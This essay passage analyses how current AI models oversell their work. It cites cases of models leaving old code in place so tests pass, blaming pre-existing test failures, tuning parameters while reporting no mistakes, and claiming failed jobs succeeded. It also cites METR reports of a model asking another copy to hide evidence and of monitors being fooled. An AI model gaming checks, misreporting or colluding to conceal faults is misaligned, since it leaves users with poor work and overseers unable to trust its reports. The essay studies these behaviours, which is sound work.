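In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through when told to. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the ability to stop partway or test its work. The existing tests all passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had carried out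 the rewrite, it said it hadn't.

Readers who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described similar experiences. One reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed the test had already been failing. Another quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper. Schwartz asked Claude to double-check for mistakes, and it reported none. He later found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match, removed part of an uncertainty estimate as too large, and smoothed the resulting curve.

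Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that flawed grading of hard-to-check tasks has taught models habits that make their work look good. His evidence is mostly one person's experience, and he says that he pushes models closer to their limits than most users do. He gave a probability of about 70% that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that even experts have trouble judging. A commenter noted that Anthropic already claimed improvements on many of the problems he describes for Opus 4.7.

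Asking a second AI to review the work helped him somewhat. The first AI's reports sometimes convinced the reviewer that a task was complete when it wasn't, occasionally even after he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. In an appendix to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he estimates that measures aimed at particular faults fixed about 80% of one and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to judge less well when the system used its own reviews to decide what to do next, which optimised the work against them.

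Some of this work may become easier to check with time. One reader pointed out that even if nobody can judge a strategy memo today, its predictions will have come true or failed six months later. Developers could collect these outcomes and train on them. Under Christiano's definition, this would make the quality of some memos accessible, but it wouldn't help with advice whose consequences take decades to appear.

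### Four explanations

A false or incomplete answer can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. The model may not know the truth. It may know but never have learned to report it. It may be giving the answer that evaluators reward, or it may be misleading people to achieve something else. Developers can try to tell these apart by changing the conditions and seeing how the answer changes:

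| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | The answer stays wrong however people ask, and nothing in the model's reasoning or activations points to the right one |
| It never learned to report | A direct question brings out the truth, and its reports omit good news as often as bad |
| It answers to please the evaluator | Its errors flatter its work, and become rarer when the evaluator can check |
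| It pursues another goal | It keeps up a falsehood in different settings, even when honesty would score better |

The simplest explanation for the research papers that reviewers rejected is that the model lacked the knowledge to write better ones. Lack of knowledge probably also explains most of the wrong answers in the 2024 reading experiment, but it doesn't explain why the arguments for those answers became more persuasive. The increase in persuasiveness is consistent with a model that learned to please its evaluator without knowing the right answers.

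Greenblatt's cases are harder to attribute to ignorance, since the models often gave the right answer as soon as he asked. But a model may notice a flaw for the first time when a question prompts it to recheck its work. Developers could test for this by showing the same record to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy finds the flaw just as easily, the first model's admission doesn't prove that it had recognised the flaw when it wrote its report. In a less ambiguous example, a setup script for new machines failed and printed error messages, but the model that ran it reported that the job was done.

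Greenblatt asked a model to show him examples from a dataset in which each question was meant to take several steps to answer. The questions gave away one of the intermediate answers, but the model presented the examples without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the problem immediately. Perhaps it didn't mention the problem at first because training had never rewarded it for raising problems unprompted.

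The overall pattern points more towards pleasing the evaluator, because the errors mostly make the work look better than it is. The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, where an omission was also less obvious, and they almost never expressed doubt about their own work. However, users are more likely to notice a false claim of success than a false admission of failure, so confirming the pattern would require a systematic count of both.

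Even if this explanation is right, the models needn't be human simulators. A model could earn approval by habitually ending every task with a confident list of achievements, without predicting what a particular person believes. This difference affects how far the problem extends, because a habit can fail when an evaluator looks closely, while a model that predicts the evaluator would adapt to what that evaluator is likely to check.

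A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* who works at an AI company agreed that current models oversell their work but disputed that they have a coherent motive to deceive. The commenter thought the models follow simple learned rules, usually admit mistakes when asked, and don't pursue harmful goals from one situation to the next. The commenter considered this behavior less dangerous than strategic deception because it is easier to detect. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He was less certain that models never deliberately cover up mistakes, partly because an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so.

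METR also reports incidents that OpenAI had shared with it. In some, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment alone doesn't establish that a model has a goal other than approval, since hiding faults can also help a model gain approval. Repeatedly giving up reward to achieve the same outcome would be stronger evidence, but none of these reports describes a model doing that.

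METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR warned that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have either improved or learned to hide it. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Access to a model's reasoning may help to tell an improved model from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which one of its researchers played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. This advantage lasts only as long as models plan in text that people can read and training doesn't teach them to omit the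 revealing parts.

### Looking for the competitive disadvantage

Two of these sources suggest that hard-to-check work may fall behind. Greenblatt guessed that overselling already did slightly more damage to safety research than to research on making models more capable. He expected the difference to grow as companies fixed the faults that cost them money. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

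If they are right, AI systems will help people most with the goals that are easiest to measure, much as in Christiano's example of a company that runs on A/B tests. But his second claim also requires rivals to gain influence from what people can't check. In Greenblatt's examples, the user lost time and got poor work, but no rival gained anything from what the model left out. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating improved its results on a test but didn't give it lasting resources.

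Researchers could test the claim more directly with a simulation in which agents built on the same model run competing companies with equal budgets. One group would aim for profit in the accounts. A second would aim for a healthy company, as judged by people who see only reports. A third would have the same aim as the second, but its judges could also see the simulation's hidden debts, damaged code and lost trust. If the first group outperformed the second but not the third, inaccessible information would be the likely cause. Kirgis, Chen, METR and Greenblatt were asking different questions, and none ran this experiment.

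Their evidence also leaves out the failures that should worry Christiano most. Someone could check the work in each case, because the NeurIPS authors knew their subject, METR could inspect the model's methods, and Greenblatt could run the program. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers can correct faults as long as people can still establish the truth like this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how, once they can't, AI agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with serious errors that neither the agents nor the people reviewing it notice. This could happen without any model scheming. The developers would then deploy the next model believing they had aligned it.
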